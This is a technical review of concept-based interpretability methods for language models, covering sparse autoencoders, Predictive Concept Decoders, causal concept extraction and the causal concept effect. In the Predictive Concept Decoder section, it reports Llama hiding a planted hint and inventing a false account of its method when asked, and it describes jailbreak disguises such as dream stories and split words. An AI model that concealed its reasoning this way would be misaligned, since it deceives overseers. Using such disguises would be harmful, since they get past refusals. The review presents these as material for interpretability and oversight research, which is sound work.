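| Model | Labels changed, HI-Concept | Labels changed, ClassifSAE | Texts on which a concept is active, HI-Concept | Texts on which a concept is active, ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
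| BERT | 29.7% | 9.9% | 39.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J | 26.2% | 12.0% | 59.1% | 9.7% |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 16.4% | 11.3% | 61.8% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.3% | 17.6% | 61.3% | 10.1% |

HI-Concept had the larger effect on six of the seven models, including the three missing from the table, but not on the Llama model. Le Bail and colleagues say its strong results are to be expected, because its loss includes a proxy for the measure. ClassifSAE's low activation rates are likewise to be expected, because its loss targets them directly.

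Similarity in meaning between the texts that activate the same concept is a fairer basis for comparison, because neither method trains on it. Le Bail and colleagues estimated this similarity with a separate language model, and ClassifSAE scored higher than HI-Concept on all seven models. HI-Concept also scored below ConceptSHAP on all seven, so the causality term appears to make concepts less coherent.

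A plausible reason for this is that the simplest way to give a concept a large effect on the answer is to make it a copy of the answer. Removing a concept that fires on all sports articles will change many labels, but "the model answered sports because of its sports concept" explains very little. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on AG-News, impact was highest with five concepts, close to the number of topics. Methods can also restate the output more easily when they work closer to it. In the same tests, concepts from the last layer mostly corresponded to one topic each, while concepts from earlier layers mixed the topics more and included one made up mostly of adjectives.

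### Matching every possible next token

A label on one task is a small part of what a language model produces. An end-to-end SAE, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens and so needs no particular task. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, describe how they trained a version of it. They first run the language model normally and record its next-token probabilities, p. They then replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers and record the new probabilities, p′. Training minimises

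KL(p, p′) = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / p′(token)),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If the model originally gave "yes" 60 percent and "no" 40 percent, and the reconstruction leads to 50 percent each, the divergence is about 0.02.

Unlike reconstruction error, this loss doesn't penalise the SAE for getting the writing style of a biography wrong if the style doesn't affect the next token. The SAE can therefore use its limited number of features for things that do affect it.

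However, matching the output doesn't guarantee that the later layers produce it in the usual way. Suppose the model represents only "lawyer" at the chosen layer and works out the income level afterwards. An end-to-end SAE could write "high income" directly into the activations and produce the same output. The explanation would include a concept that the model had not yet computed at that layer. HI-Concept's auto-encoding term reduces this risk by keeping the reconstructed activations close to the originals.

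Output matching may also be too easy a goal. Huang and colleagues trained one version of the SAE to match the model's probabilities at the tokens being reconstructed and another to match them on the text that follows. For both, automated scores of how well descriptions fit the features stopped improving as the training data grew. Huang and colleagues suggest that the KL loss may be easier to satisfy than reconstruction and so teach the SAE less, but they haven't tested this explanation.

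### Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce go further than matching probabilities. Their Predictive Concept Decoder (PCD), from December 2025, answers questions about a model in ordinary language, using a short list of concepts from the model's activations.

A PCD has an encoder and a decoder. At each token, the encoder takes the activations h from one layer of the model under study and computes

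h′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc h + b_enc).

Each row of W_enc is the direction of one concept, so W_enc h measures how strongly each concept is present, and b_enc adds a constant for each. TopK keeps only the k largest values, as in a Top-K SAE, and W_emb turns them back into a vector h′ with the same number of dimensions as h. Unlike an SAE's loss, this loss does not require h′ to resemble h.

The decoder is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives h′ where it would normally receive embedded text, followed by a question such as whether the assistant assumes that the user is a woman. It never receives the original activations, so all its information about them must come through the selected concepts. The encoder never receives the question, because it could then reserve one concept for "yes" and another for "no". Since it has to serve all questions,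 it must pass on information that is generally useful.

The model under study was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The encoder read activations from layer 15 and had 32,768 concepts, eight times the number of coordinates in the activations. It kept 16 concepts at each token.

#### Pretraining on web text

To train both parts without labels, Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. Llama processes the first two pieces, and the encoder compresses its activations for the middle one. The decoder must then predict the last piece token by token. If s_1 to s_16 are its tokens and H is the encoded middle piece, the loss is

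L = −Σ_t log P(s_t | s_1, …, s_{t−1}, H).

The decoder isn't given the first piece, but Llama's activations for the middle piece may contain information about it. If the first piece introduces a nurse and the middle one refers to her only as "she", the encoder can help the decoder by passing on the occupation.

In a training run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing among the top 16 for any token. Huang and colleagues added a term that moves the directions of the inactive concepts closest to the current activations slightly towards those activations. This kept more than 90 percent of the concepts in use. They used the 72-million-token version for all later tests because the concepts' interpretability improved little with more training.

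The pretraining target is the text that follows on the web page, not what Llama would have written. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match Llama's own probabilities, and the results were similar but slightly worse. In an end-to-end SAE, the reconstruction goes back into the model under study, so a feature helps only if that model's later layers respond to it. In a PCD, another network reads the concepts and can benefit from information that Llama's later layers ignore. A concept that helps the decoder is therefore not necessarily one that Llama uses, and in this respect the encoder resembles a probe. The decoder starts as a copy of Llama, which may make it respond to similar information, but training then changes it.

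#### Fine-tuning on questions

The decoder next learns to answer questions using SynthSys, a dataset of conversations in which the model has made an assumption about the user. In one conversation, a system message mentions that the user is a woman, and the user asks about brain fog. The decoder receives only the activations for the user's message and must choose the gender that the assistant assumes. The labels are based on Llama's answers to several questions about each conversation, and the dataset includes only conversations in which those answers consistently fitted the attribute.

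At this stage, Huang and colleagues freeze the encoder and train only the decoder, mixing in web text to limit forgetting. The encoder's concepts therefore stay the same and are never shaped by Llama's answers. The decoder captures Llama's behaviour by learning which combinations of concepts go with which assumptions.

### User attributes, hints and implanted concepts

Huang and colleagues compared PCDs with asking Llama about itself and with LatentQA, a decoder that answers questions from the full activations without passing them through a list of concepts.

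The decoder was trained on 78 of the 80 user attributes in SynthSys and tested on the other two, gender and age. With little pretraining, the PCD was much less accurate than LatentQA, but from 36 million tokens onward it did about as well. Sixteen concepts per token therefore kept enough information to roughly match LatentQA, which used the complete activations. The concepts' descriptions were less clear than the decoder's answers. For one user whom Llama assumed to be male, the descriptions of the relevant concepts mentioned the names "Jeff" and "Luis", so a reader would have to infer the gender.

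In the test with secret hints, Huang and colleagues asked Llama for the 9,950th to the 9,999th primes, which it could not recall unaided. Each prompt also gave the answer as a "top-secret shortcut" and told Llama to pretend that it had worked out the number alone. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever method. The decoders revealed the hint far more often than Llama did. The best was a PCD that read the raw activations, with the concept list removed at test time, and LatentQA came a close second. With the normal 16 concepts, the PCD could not usefully detect the hint until it had been pretrained on 72 million tokens.

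The order of these results is a problem for PCDs, because an analyst can trace an answer to concepts only if the concept list is in place. The same problem arose in a test on jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues took 50 dangerous actions that Llama normally refuses to help with and disguised each request in three ways. They then asked what the assistant was thinking about and counted how often the answer named the action. When the request was part of a story about a dream, the PCD with 16 concepts named the action 50 percent of the time, and every other method did so less than 30 percent of the time. When the prompt split the request into separate words within a game, removing the concept list more than tripled the PCD's score.

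To test implanted concepts, the researchers used 58 words, such as "oceans", "trumpets" and "denim", from earlier work on whether Claude models can notice changes to their own activations. For each word, they wrote a short passage that hinted at it and a similar one that didn't, then subtracted the second passage's activations from the first's. They added the difference to Llama's activations for the message "Hi." and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts. The PCD named the implanted concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself, although it had never been trained on altered activations. With enough pretraining, the version with 16 concepts did as well as the version without the concept list. The PCD also made plain errors, such as answering that the assistant was thinking about virtual assistants when the implanted concept was "dog".

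### Reasons and good guesses

A PCD is useful for explaining a behaviour only if its answers describe what happened inside the model. But the decoder is a capable language model and may be able to guess the answer from the prompt.

Nothing in the architecture prevents the concept list from carrying the content of the prompt. Choosing 16 concepts from 32,768 can convey about 196 bits of information per token, before counting the strengths, while 17 bits are enough to identify any token in Llama's vocabulary of roughly 128,000. A linear encoder won't use that capacity perfectly, but there is ample room. In the hint test, one of the PCD's sample answers repeated the instruction to pretend. A person who had read the prompt would also say that the assistant was using the shortcut, without knowing anything about its activations.

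The choice of prompts makes a guess even more likely to be right. Huang and colleagues scored the hint test only on prompts that contained a hint, and the jailbreak test only on attacks that had worked. A decoder that always reported a hint, or always named the dangerous action, would have scored perfectly. Ruling this out would require testing prompts with a hint that Llama ignored, or attacks that it resisted, and checking that the decoder's answers changed accordingly. Asking Llama about the hint is also a weak baseline, since its prompt included an instruction to conceal the hint.

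The implanted concepts are much better evidence that the decoder reads activations, because the word "Hi." gives no clue to any of them. But they don't show that the decoder can identify the reasons for an answer, because the experimenters didn't test whether the concepts it named had affected the model's answers.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder sometimes produces surprising claims that are hard to verify. They reply that an analyst can check these claims against the concepts. Each concept has a description, generated without the decoder from the texts that activate the concept most. If the decoder's explanation is that legal liability influenced an answer, and a concept described as relating to legal matters was active, that concept is partly independent evidence for the explanation.

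The most convincing example is an arithmetic error that Llama often makes, answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30 percent of cases, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90 percent. Meng and colleagues had found in 2024 that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects such errors. The decoder's answer therefore agrees with the result of an intervention on the model itself.

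The evidence for the causal claim comes from the intervention. Agreement between the decoder and the descriptions shows that the activations contain information about dates, but both draw on the same encoder, and 9.11 looks like a date whether or not that causes the error. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the same concepts are active when Llama compares two decimals correctly. If that rate were also above 90 percent, the presence of these concepts would do little to explain the mistakes.

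Tracing an answer to its concepts can also mean checking far more than 16 entries, because the limit of 16 concepts applies to each token. A prompt of 100 tokens can have 1,600 active entries. An analyst could find which of them the decoder relied on by deleting entries and seeing when its answer changes. This would explain the decoder's answer, but to explain Llama's behaviour, the analyst would also have to change the corresponding activations in Llama and see whether its behaviour changed.

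*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a companion post, defends the general approach by arguing that a list of features is valuable because people can inspect it, whether or not the features are the model's true units of computation. It proposes training assistants on tasks that require knowledge of the model's internals, such as predicting the results of interventions. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest giving an assistant a description of a behaviour, having it choose neurons to remove, and rewarding it if that behaviour changes while others stay the same. The assistant would not be rewarded for a good guess from the prompt, because the reward would depend on the effect of removing the neurons.

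## The view that concepts are what must change for the behaviour to change

A loss that rewards concepts for their effect on the output can produce concepts that merely copy the output. Goyal and colleagues also train on the output, but they restrict how concepts may differ from one behaviour class to another. In the income example, changing the gender is necessary and sufficient to move a male accountant's biography into the female accountants' class, so gender is the causal differentiating concept for those two classes. The method looks for a few concepts such that changing just one of them can move an input from one class to another. They prove that it recovers the true mediating concepts, up to order and scale, if its assumptions hold.

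### What "unsupervised" means here

Goyal and colleagues call the algorithm unsupervised because it needs no concept labels. The analyst doesn't have to mark which biographies describe women, write prompts that differ only in gender, or specify in advance how the concepts produce the answer. But training does need a behaviour label for every input. These labels are easy to get because they come from the language model's own outputs, but they are still supervision. Labels or further assumptions are necessary because otherwise infinitely many sets of concepts fit the same activations.

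Goyal and colleagues also used concept labels to tune their encoder. For the biographies, they chose the depth and width that gave the best disentanglement score on validation data, and computing that score requires each person's true gender and income level. For refusal, where they had no true concepts, they reused the settings that had worked best on the biographies. The analyst must also decide how many concepts to look for.

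### The assumed model of the behaviour

The method assumes a simple high-level model of the behaviour in which the text affects the behaviour class, c, only through the mediating concepts, z. The analyst never writes this model down, whereas causal abstraction, an older approach, requires a full specification.

The first assumption concerns the last step, from concepts to classes:

p(c | z) = exp(w_c · z) / Σ_j exp(w_j · z).

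Each class has a vector of weights, w_c, and its score w_c · z is a weighted sum of the concepts. Goyal and colleagues call this relationship logit-linear. They justify it by noting that a language model's last step computes token scores from the final activations in the same linear way. Applying it to behaviour classes extends this reasoning, since one class can cover thousands of wordings or a range of probabilities.

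The income example can satisfy this assumption. Let g be 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and let o be 1, 0 or −1 for a high, middle or low income. Suppose the scores are 4o for the "high" class, −4o for "low", 2g for "upper middle" and −2g for "lower middle". A male lawyer then belongs to the "high" class with probability 0.88, and a female accountant belongs to "lower middle" with probability 0.78.

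A weighted sum of concepts can't account for some behaviours. Suppose the income question had only two behaviour classes, and the model answered "yes" for male lawyers and female painters but "no" for female lawyers and male painters. No weighted sum of gender and income could produce that pattern, because the effect of each concept reverses when the other changes.

### One concept for each pair of classes

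The definition of a causal differentiating concept uses an interchange intervention, which copies the value of one concept from one input to another. This intervention takes place in the high-level model, so it doesn't require editing a biography or changing activations.

Let k and l be two classes. A concept r differentiates them if it is both sufficient and necessary. It is sufficient if, for at least one input in k and one in l, copying r from the l input to the k input moves the k input into l. It is necessary if copying any other single concept never does this for any such pair of inputs.

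| Pair of classes | Differentiating concept | A change that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| High and upper middle | income level | male lawyer to male accountant |
| High and lower middle | income level | female lawyer to female accountant |
| High and low | income level | lawyer to painter |
| Upper middle and lower middle | gender | male accountant to female accountant |
| Upper middle and low | income level | male accountant to painter |
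| Lower middle and low | income level | female accountant to painter |

The first row shows why sufficiency requires the change to work for only some inputs. Giving a female lawyer a middle income moves her to "lower middle", so only a male lawyer can reach "upper middle" this way. Income level also meets the necessary condition, because a lawyer stays in the "high" class regardless of gender. In the fourth row, the two groups have the same income level, so copying it changes nothing.

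The second assumption, 1-sparsity, is that every concept differentiates at least one pair of classes. Gender satisfies this assumption because it differentiates one of the six pairs. If the model treated male and female accountants alike, gender would differentiate no pair and wouldn't be a mediating concept either.

"Necessary" has a narrower meaning here than usual, because the condition covers only changes to the other concepts one at a time. A behaviour can satisfy it even if changing two of them together would also lead to class l.

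### The two losses

The encoder, τ, reads the activations h from the model's final layer and outputs a short vector ẑ = τ(h), with one number for each concept. A single linear layer then predicts the behaviour class from ẑ:

p̂(c | x) = exp(q_c · ẑ) / Σ_j exp(q_j · ẑ).

The first loss is the cross-entropy,

L_pred = −Σ_i log p̂(c_i | x_i),

which is small when the prediction gives each input's actual class a high probability. (The formula in the preprint has no minus sign, but the proof treats the loss as cross-entropy.) Because ẑ has only two or three coordinates, the encoder has little room for hobbies and home towns that don't help to predict the class.

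The second loss, which Goyal and colleagues call contrastive, looks for a one-concept difference between two classes:

L_shift(k, l) = min ‖τ(h_l) − τ(h_k) − δ_kl‖².

Here h_k and h_l are the activations for an input from each class, and the minimum runs over such pairs of inputs. The shift δ_kl is a vector with exactly one nonzero coordinate, and training adjusts it together with the encoder.

Taking the minimum matters because most pairs of biographies differ in more than one concept. A female lawyer and a male accountant differ in both gender and income, but that pair need not count toward the loss if there is a male lawyer to compare with the accountant. Goyal and colleagues call the resulting matches "pseudo" counterfactual pairs. The two biographies in each pair describe different people, with different hobbies and home towns, but they stand in for one biography before and after an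 edit.

Comparing all possible pairs would be slow, so for each input Goyal and colleagues sample five examples from the other class and keep the closest match, searching over the coordinates for the shift. This shortcut can leave an input without any correct match. For example, everyone in the "upper middle" class is a man, so all five samples for a female lawyer differ from her in gender as well as income. Her part of the loss then stays above zero even if the encoder has found the right concepts.

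### Why the shifts must span every dimension

The idea of guessing shifts comes from Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio's *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (2022). In their main example, an agent moves balls around a scene, and an encoder has to recover the balls' positions from images taken before and after each move. The encoder could trivially solve this by outputting zero for every image if every guessed shift were also zero, so they require the guessed shifts to span all d dimensions, where d is the number of factors to recover.

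Goyal and colleagues impose the same requirement. Their prediction loss already penalises an encoder that always outputs zero, since the classes can't be predicted from a constant output. However, it doesn't prevent a partial collapse, in which the encoder uses the first coordinate to rank the biographies by their probability of "yes" and keeps the second constant. The linear layer could still separate the four ranges, and any two classes would differ in only one coordinate. Both losses could be close to zero, yet the only concept would be the answer itself. The span requirement excludes this solution because at least one shift has to use the second coordinate.

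### What prediction alone can establish

The first theorem states that, under the logit-linear assumption, an encoder that minimises the prediction loss recovers the concepts up to an affine map:

ẑ = Az + b,

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The reason is that the loss reaches its minimum when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Taking logarithms of both gives, for every class,

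q_c · ẑ = w_c · z + b_x,

where b_x depends on the input but is the same for all classes. Subtracting one class's equation from the others removes b_x and leaves m − 1 linear equations, where m is the number of classes. Solving them for the d coordinates of ẑ takes at least d equations, so the method needs more classes than concepts.

This condition, m > d, appears only in the appendix. It limits the method more than the number of class pairs suggests, since four classes form six pairs but allow at most three concepts. The weights must also differ enough for the equations to be independent.

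An affine map can still mix the concepts. Suppose the encoder outputs

ẑ₁ = g + o and ẑ₂ = g − o.

The linear layer can recover the score for the "high" class, 4o, as 2ẑ₁ − 2ẑ₂, and the score for "upper middle", 2g, as ẑ₁ + ẑ₂. The predicted probabilities don't change, so the prediction loss is the same for these coordinates as for gender and income. But neither coordinate is a concept anyone would name, and changing an accountant's gender changes both.

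### How one-coordinate shifts remove the mixing

According to the second theorem, adding the 1-sparse assumption and the contrastive loss identifies the concepts up to order and scale. The proof adapts the argument of Ahuja and colleagues. Take two inputs that truly differ only in concept r, by an amount u, and suppose that their encodings differ only in coordinate s, by an amount t. Since ẑ = Az + b, the two differences must satisfy

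t e_s = u A e_r,

where e_r is the vector with 1 in position r and 0 elsewhere. The product A e_r is column r of A, so that column has a single nonzero entry, in row s. Concept r therefore affects only one learned coordinate. If every concept has such a pair, every column has a single nonzero entry, and the spanning requirement gives each concept a coordinate of its own. A can then only reorder and rescale the concepts.

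With the sums and differences above, a male accountant is at (1, 1) and a female accountant is at (−1, −1), so changing one coordinate can't move the first to the position of the second. Everyone in "upper middle" is at (1, 1) and everyone in "lower middle" is at (−1, −1), so the error occurs whichever biographies are chosen. The contrastive loss therefore favours an encoder in which gender has its own coordinate.

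The first theorem relies on information that behaviour labels may not contain. With the scores used above, a male lawyer has a 12 percent probability of falling into "upper middle" and a female lawyer about 0.2 percent. The difference between these small probabilities lets the encoder learn a lawyer's gender from the prediction loss. Clustering, however, gives every lawyer the same label, "high", so the labels don't distinguish male lawyers from female ones. The loss also can't reach its minimum, because the formula for p̂ never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. An encoder may still learn to recognise gender from the accountants and apply the same rule to lawyers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

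### When the closest match is the wrong one

In Ahuja and colleagues' setting, the learner receives the same scene before and after each change. Goyal and colleagues have to find matching inputs, and an encoder that mixes concepts can match the wrong ones. For example, if the encoder's coordinates are the sum and difference of gender and profession, a male lawyer is at (2, 0) and a female painter is at (−2, 0). They differ in both concepts but in only one learned coordinate, so the contrastive loss for "high" and "low" is zero.

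The proof of Goyal and colleagues rules out such false matches with the necessary condition. A female lawyer, at (0, −2), and a male painter, at (0, 2), belong to the same two classes and have the same first coordinate, so a change in the first coordinate can't be necessary. But the loss only requires that a match exist, not that the learned coordinates meet the necessary condition. The proof also needs an input whose concepts differ by one particular amount, and such an input may not exist when a concept, such as gender, has only two values. In the income example this doesn't matter, because the loss for the two middle classes penalises the mixed encoder anyway.

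Other sets of classes offer less protection. Suppose the biographies have only two income levels, and each combination of income and gender is its own behaviour class. The second assumption holds, since each concept differentiates some pairs of classes. But high-income men and low-income women differ in both concepts, as do high-income women and low-income men, so changing one concept is not enough to turn one class into the other in either pair. The theorem requires only one suitable pair of classes for each concept, but the data don't show which pairs are suitable.

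If training gave all six pairs equal weight, the wrong concepts would give a lower loss than the correct ones. With each concept coded as 0 or 1, the correct coordinates leave a total squared error of 2, all of it from the two pairs that differ in both concepts. Rotating the coordinates by 22.5 degrees lowers the total to about 1.17, and the prediction loss stays the same because the linear layer can undo the rotation. An analyst could drop the two pairs that differ in both concepts, but choosing them would require some of the knowledge about the concepts that the method is meant to discover.

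### Too few classes and more than one cause

Two behaviour classes form only one pair, and a pair has at most one differentiating concept, because that concept must be the only one whose change is enough to move an input to the other class. Suppose the coarse split by whether "yes" is more likely than "no" puts lawyers and male accountants in one class and female accountants and painters in the other. Changing a male accountant's gender would move him to the second class, and so would giving him a low income. Since either change is enough, neither is necessary, so neither gender nor income level is a differentiating concept.

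The same happens whenever either of two concepts can trigger a behaviour. For example, a model might refuse any request that is harmful or asks for someone's private data. Either property is enough to cause a refusal, so neither meets the necessary condition.

Finer classes can sometimes solve this. If the model words its refusals differently for harmful requests and for private data, the analyst can separate the two kinds. Harmfulness then distinguishes requests that get the first kind of refusal from acceptable ones, and privacy does the same for the second kind. A request with both properties is not a problem if the model consistently gives it one of the two refusals. But if the wording is always the same, the analyst can't use the outputs to separate the refusals. An encoder with one coordinate could still learn "reason to refuse", which is accurate but doesn't show which reason applied.

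Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsity assumption is hard to verify for a given model or dataset. They take the concepts they found for refusal as a sign that it suits natural data. This is weak support, because the loss rewards one-coordinate differences, so training should produce some even if the assumption is false. A better check, as with dictionaries, would be to retrain the encoder and see whether the same concepts reappear. If they didn't, that would show that something had gone wrong, though the check couldn't prove the assumptions true.

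Even stable concepts may not be the ones the language model uses. Training relies on recorded activations and labels, and the interchange interventions remain hypothetical, so the encoder, like a probe, may read a concept from something merely correlated with it.

### Pairs of texts instead of behaviour classes

A method can use sparse changes without any behaviour labels. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) train autoencoders on pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts, so no one has to record which concepts changed. In one example, two descriptions of spectacle frames differ in colour, texture and attractiveness, while the shape and the object stay the same.

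A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) takes the difference between the two texts' activations, Δh, and reconstructs it from a vector of concept changes, Δẑ:

Δẑ = W_e(Δh − b_d) + b_e

Δĥ = W_d Δẑ + b_d.

The goal of training is to minimise the average of ‖Δh − Δĥ‖² while keeping the average number of nonzero entries in Δẑ below a limit. That number isn't differentiable, so Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the entries' absolute values instead.

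An ordinary SAE tries to describe everything in the activations, which may represent more concepts than they have dimensions. If the activations are a linear function of the concepts, as Joshi and colleagues assume, subtracting one text's activations from another's cancels out any concept that is the same in both, so only the concepts that change in some pair of texts remain. The activations then need at least as many dimensions as there are varying concepts, and these concepts' directions must be independent.

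Reconstruction alone again identifies the concepts only up to a linear mixture. The sparsity limit removes the mixing if, for each concept, some pairs keep it fixed and every other concept changes in at least one of those pairs. No pair has to isolate a single concept. For example, with gender, income and language, it is enough to have some pairs that differ in gender and income, some in income and language, and some in gender and language. But if gender and income always change together, the method can't separate them.

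The theorem also requires the changes to vary continuously in size. Suppose instead that gender and income always change by exactly 2, up or down. A pair that differs in both has two nonzero entries in the correct coordinates but only one in the sum-and-difference coordinates, because either the sum or the difference cancels. If most pairs differ in both concepts, the sum-and-difference coordinates are sparser. When the sizes vary continuously, this exact cancellation almost never happens.

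A two-valued concept such as gender fails this continuity condition. Joshi and colleagues suggest building pairs from any two prompts in a dataset, but a continuous concept will almost never stay fixed in such a pair, because its value will differ at least slightly between two random texts. The concepts that fit best are ones that most texts lack and that vary in strength when present, such as a reference to legal matters.

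Joshi and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to test how closely the learned coordinates matched labelled concepts. A score of 1 means a perfect match, apart from order and scale.

| Dataset | SSAE | Gemma Scope SAE | Linear probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Biographies from BiasBios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
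| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The SSAE's large advantage was on word pairs that the experimenters constructed to have correlated concepts. On refusal it scored about the same as Gemma Scope, and on the biographies its results varied a lot between runs, with a spread of about 0.21 around the average. The probe did better on all the natural text, but it needed labels. Joshi and colleagues don't claim that SSAEs always outperform SAEs, and they present the experiments mainly as a check on the theory.

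The theory assumes that the SSAE has exactly one coordinate for each varying concept. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in ordinary text, so the experiments on language models used as many coordinates as the activations have. When Joshi and colleagues used more coordinates than there were varying concepts, the match with the labels fell substantially, but steering accuracy rose. A representation can therefore become better for steering while its individual coordinates become harder to interpret.

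Each column of W_d is a direction in the model's activations, so it can be used for steering. Joshi and colleagues took the column that correlated best with the gender labels in BiasBios and added it to the activations while Gemma continued prompts about typically male professions. The continuations switched to female pronouns at a lower steering strength than with Gemma Scope's direction. Part of this gap may come from a difference in the lengths of the two vectors, since a longer vector moves the activations further at the same strength.

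Goyal and colleagues' encoder provides no such direction, because it maps activations to concepts but not the reverse. It does select concepts that help to predict the behaviour. An SSAE instead finds whatever differs between its pairs of texts, so an auditor would still have to test whether the direction it finds affects the behaviour.

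## The view that concepts should be named in advance

An auditor who already suspects that gender affects the income answers can test this directly, without searching for concepts first. The auditor might predict that changing "he" to "she" lowers the probability of "yes" for accountants but doesn't change it for lawyers. If the probability changed for even one lawyer, the prediction would be refuted. With dictionaries and concept extractors, somebody must work out what each learned coordinate means before running such a test.

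People can also check a named concept without looking inside any model. For *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for concept-based explanations, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write texts from lists of concept values, such as a job applicant's gender, education and work experience. Human annotators found 94.2 percent of the specified values in the texts, but only 84.7 percent in the CVs, probably because GPT-4o filters socially sensitive details more heavily there.

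Researchers who name a concept in advance still have to decide what to measure. In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues advise researchers to state the exact quantity they want to measure, the interventions that would reveal it, and the rival explanations that the evidence can't rule out.

### The causal concept effect

For a concept in the input, the usual quantity is the causal concept effect (CaCE), which Yash Goyal, Shalit and Kim defined in 2019. It is the change in a model's output when one concept in the input changes and everything not caused by it stays fixed. If f(X) is the output for a text X, and concept C changes from c to c′, the average effect is

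CaCE(c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)].

E denotes an average over texts, and do(C = c′) means that someone sets the concept C to c′. Setting a value differs from selecting texts that already have it. If the men in a pile of CVs are mostly older than the women, comparing the two groups mixes the effects of gender and age.

The version for one individual text x is

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), ε] − f(x),

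where ε stands for everything else that went into x and that the concept doesn't cause. Ordinary data never contain the first term, because each applicant has only one gender and one history.

Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying a structural causal model, a set of rules that produce each concept from its causes plus random noise. They record the noise, change one concept and recompute the concepts that depend on it. GPT-4o then writes the new text from the same outline and background facts about the author, without randomness in its word choice.

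### One applicant as a woman and as a man

In the benchmark's rules for CVs, race, age and gender influence education:

education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise).

Women count as 0 and men as 1, and the resulting education level runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Statistical patterns in US labour data inspired these rules, but Toker and colleagues don't claim that the rules describe the world.

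In one example, race, age and noise contribute 1.15 to an applicant's education total. If the applicant is a woman, the total stays at 1.15, which rounds to a bachelor's degree, but if the applicant is a man, it rises to 1.55, which rounds to a master's. The rule for professional certificates also uses education, and the higher degree raises this applicant's certificate total from 0.40 to 0.55, enough for a certificate. A hypothetical model then scores CVs as 0.3 × (education + experience + volunteering + certificate) and adds 0.1 for men.

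| | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|
| Education | bachelor's (1) | master's (2) |
| Work experience | 6–10 years (1) | 6–10 years (1) |
| Volunteering | no (0) | no (0) |
| Certificate | no (0) | yes (1) |
| Model's score | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The individual effect of gender is 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7. Race, age and all the noise are the same in both columns. For another applicant, whose degree and certificate don't depend on gender, the effect would be 0.1. With equal numbers of both kinds of applicant, the average effect would be 0.4, which is not the individual effect for either kind.

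Only 0.1 of the 0.7 comes from the model's preference for men. The other 0.6 comes from the degree and the certificate, so a model that ignored gender would still show a gender effect of 0.6 for this applicant. An auditor looking for discrimination by the model would want to measure the effect with education and certificates also held fixed. Several of the methods below come closer to measuring this than to measuring the total effect.

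### Four ways to estimate the effect

Nobody knows the rules or the noise behind real CVs, so one solution is to have a language model write the counterfactual text. Toker and colleagues compared four instructions for the writer. The simplest names only the concept to change. The second also requires every other concept to stay fixed, while the third requires this only of the changed concept's causes. The fourth adds to the third a list of mediators (the concepts that the changed one influences) and lets them vary. For the applicant above, a perfect writer who kept everything else fixed would produce an estimate of 0.1. A writer free to vary the mediators would have to guess whether this person would have taken a master's degree as a man, and the CV contains no evidence about that.

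Rewriting also tends to change more than the concept. In one of the benchmark's pairs, the rewrite removes a mention of slight weakness from a medical forum post and adds a sentence about how fulfilling the author finds her job. If the model under study reacts to the added sentence, its reaction counts as part of the effect of weakness.

Matching avoids invented text by using existing CVs. The analyst finds CVs that have the new value of the concept and are otherwise similar to the original, averages the model's output over the closest three, and subtracts its output for the original. Matching takes less computation than rewriting, and its estimates came closest to the reference effects in the benchmark. But the result depends on how similarity is defined. One variant requires all the other concepts to match, with at most one exception. For the woman with a bachelor's degree, the closest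 matches would be men with a bachelor's degree and no certificate, so the estimate would also be near 0.1.

Concept erasure works on the activations instead of the text. Amnesic probing deletes a direction that a probe has found. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, removes everything that any linear probe could use to recover the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. It does this by making the average activations the same for texts with and without the concept. The estimated effect is

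f(h) − f(h_erased),

where f now stands for the rest of the model, h for the original activations and h_erased for the edited ones. This makes sense for a symptom such as dizziness, which a patient may simply not have. It makes less sense for gender, because removing "woman" doesn't produce "man", and Toker and colleagues used LEACE only for symptoms. The model may also store the concept in a non-linear form that survives the erasure, so a small effect doesn't prove that the concept is unused.

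The fourth option is a concept attribution method such as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. The analyst trains a linear probe for the concept and takes its weights as a vector, v. The sensitivity of the output to the concept is then

S(x) = ∇f(h) · v,

where ∇f(h) is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. A positive value means that a small step towards the concept raises the output. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its examples with a positive S, so it describes a whole dataset and says nothing about the size of the effect. Because v comes from a probe, it can also pick up correlated concepts. To get an importance score, Toker and colleagues used such vectors as the concepts in ConceptSHAP.

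### Causal abstraction

All four methods estimate how much a concept matters, but they don't test how the language model combines it with others. Causal abstraction requires the analyst to write down a complete high-level model, with named variables and a rule for each, before testing whether the network behaves like that model under intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, presents the method as protection against "just-so" stories with no basis in the network's internals.

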